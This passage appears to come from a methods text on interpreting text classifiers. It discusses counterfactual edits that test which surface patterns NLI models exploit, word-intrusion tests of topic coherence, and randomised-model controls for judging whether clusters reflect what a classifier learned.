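They demonstrate this with sentence pairs that share most of their words even though the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. RoBERTa-large classified 93.6% of such pairs correctly when they came from its usual data, but only 56.2% in a specially built test set. That set contains constructions rare in the usual data, so some of the failures may have nothing to do with shared words.

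*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) avoids part of this problem by removing the suspect feature while keeping the meaning. The team trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, another collection of sentence pairs with the same three classes as SNLI. A language model proposed surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, so a pattern resembles a cluster with an exact membership rule. The team kept the patterns that were associated with a class in two separate parts of the data, then checked whether the classifier chose that class too often for texts that contained the pattern but belonged to another class.

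For each remaining pattern, GPT-4o made small edits that removed the pattern but kept the relation between the two sentences, such as changing "will never grow" to "will stay the same size". The code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a second language model checked the meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava counted a pattern as exploited only if the edits lowered the classifier's probability for the associated class by more than a set minimum and the drop was statistically significant.

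The edits confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for BERT and 6 for RoBERTa. The patterns included known ones involving negation and shared words. BERT relied on patterns for contradiction that RoBERTa did not, although both had learned from the same data. On film reviews, the method confirmed none. A list of correlations in the data could not have shown these differences.

When a text contained several patterns, GPT-4o removed them together by default, so an effect credited to one pattern may partly belong to another. On a data set of toxic comments, the team also ran a stricter version that removed one pattern and kept the others. They also used the patterns to rebalance the training of a toxicity classifier. The classifier was 70.1% accurate on the group of comments where it did worst, matching a method that needs people to label which demographic groups each comment mentions.

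Edits like these supply information that may be missing from the classifier's behaviour on ordinary text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves a similar result for edits to a model's internal vectors. If an edit moves the vectors in a direction in which the observed ones never differ, the observations alone can't determine the size or sign of its effect.

A summary should report how many edits succeeded, because a "validated" cluster may have had only one success. *ToxLens* (2026), which clusters molecular fragments that a model associates with toxicity, labels a cluster "counterfactual_validated" if at least one occurrence in it passed the test.

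### Themes that readers supply

Annotators who agree may all be reading the same theme into a list. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues devised a stricter test called word intrusion and applied it to topic models, which group a corpus's vocabulary into topics based on which words occur together.

"Reading Tea Leaves" took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word that was improbable in that topic but prominent in another. Eight crowd workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. The score is the share of workers who found the intruder, and guessing gives one in six. With "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig", "cow" and "apple", nearly everyone picks "apple". One topic from *The New York Times* contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis"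 as the intruder, although it belonged to the topic.

*Automatically Inferring Gender Associations from Language* (2019) used the test on word clusters, showing annotators four words from a cluster and one random word. Annotators found the random word 53% of the time for clusters from writing about celebrities and 49% of the time for clusters from writing about professors. Guessing would give 20%, so the rates corrected for chance are 41% and 36%. The paper tested the cluster labels separately by showing annotators a label and a word and asking whether the word fitted. A good label should fit words from its cluster far more often than random words.

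Word intrusion measures coherence, which *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) describes as the sense that a set of terms forms a recognisable category. It doesn't measure faithfulness, which is whether the cluster reflects how the classifier works. A list copied from a thesaurus, such as "dirty", "grimy", "filthy", "dusty" and "stained", would pass easily even though it didn't come from a classifier.

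A model with more coherent topics can be less accurate. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model, and the one that usually predicted unseen text best had the least coherent topics. Classifiers are different from topic models, but the result is a reason not to choose a clustering just because it reads best.

### Randomised models and labels

An analyst can test how much of the clusters' coherence comes from the classifier's training by running the whole pipeline on classifiers that can't have learned the task. One control classifier has random final layers in place of the trained ones, and another is trained normally but on shuffled labels, which are unrelated to the texts. Annotators then sort the lists from all three classifiers without knowing which classifier produced each list. Unlike the decoy words used to check count coverage, the lists from the two control classifiers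 contain any themes that the language model, the attribution method and the corpus produce together. The results of Zafar and colleagues on untrained classifiers, and of Korznikov and colleagues on partly random autoencoders, give reason to expect such themes.

Suppose annotators can cluster 62.5% of the top terms from the hotel classifier, 50% from the version with random layers and 45% from the version with shuffled labels. Most of the apparent coherence would then come from something other than learning to recognise complaints, such as the subjects that all hotel reviews share.

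That would only mean that the neatness of the list was no evidence that the classifier had learned a concept of cleanliness. The classifier might still respond to dirt, and swapping in unlisted words could show that it does. The analyst should also repeat each control with several random seeds, because a classifier trained on shuffled labels can memorise a different set of accidental words each time.
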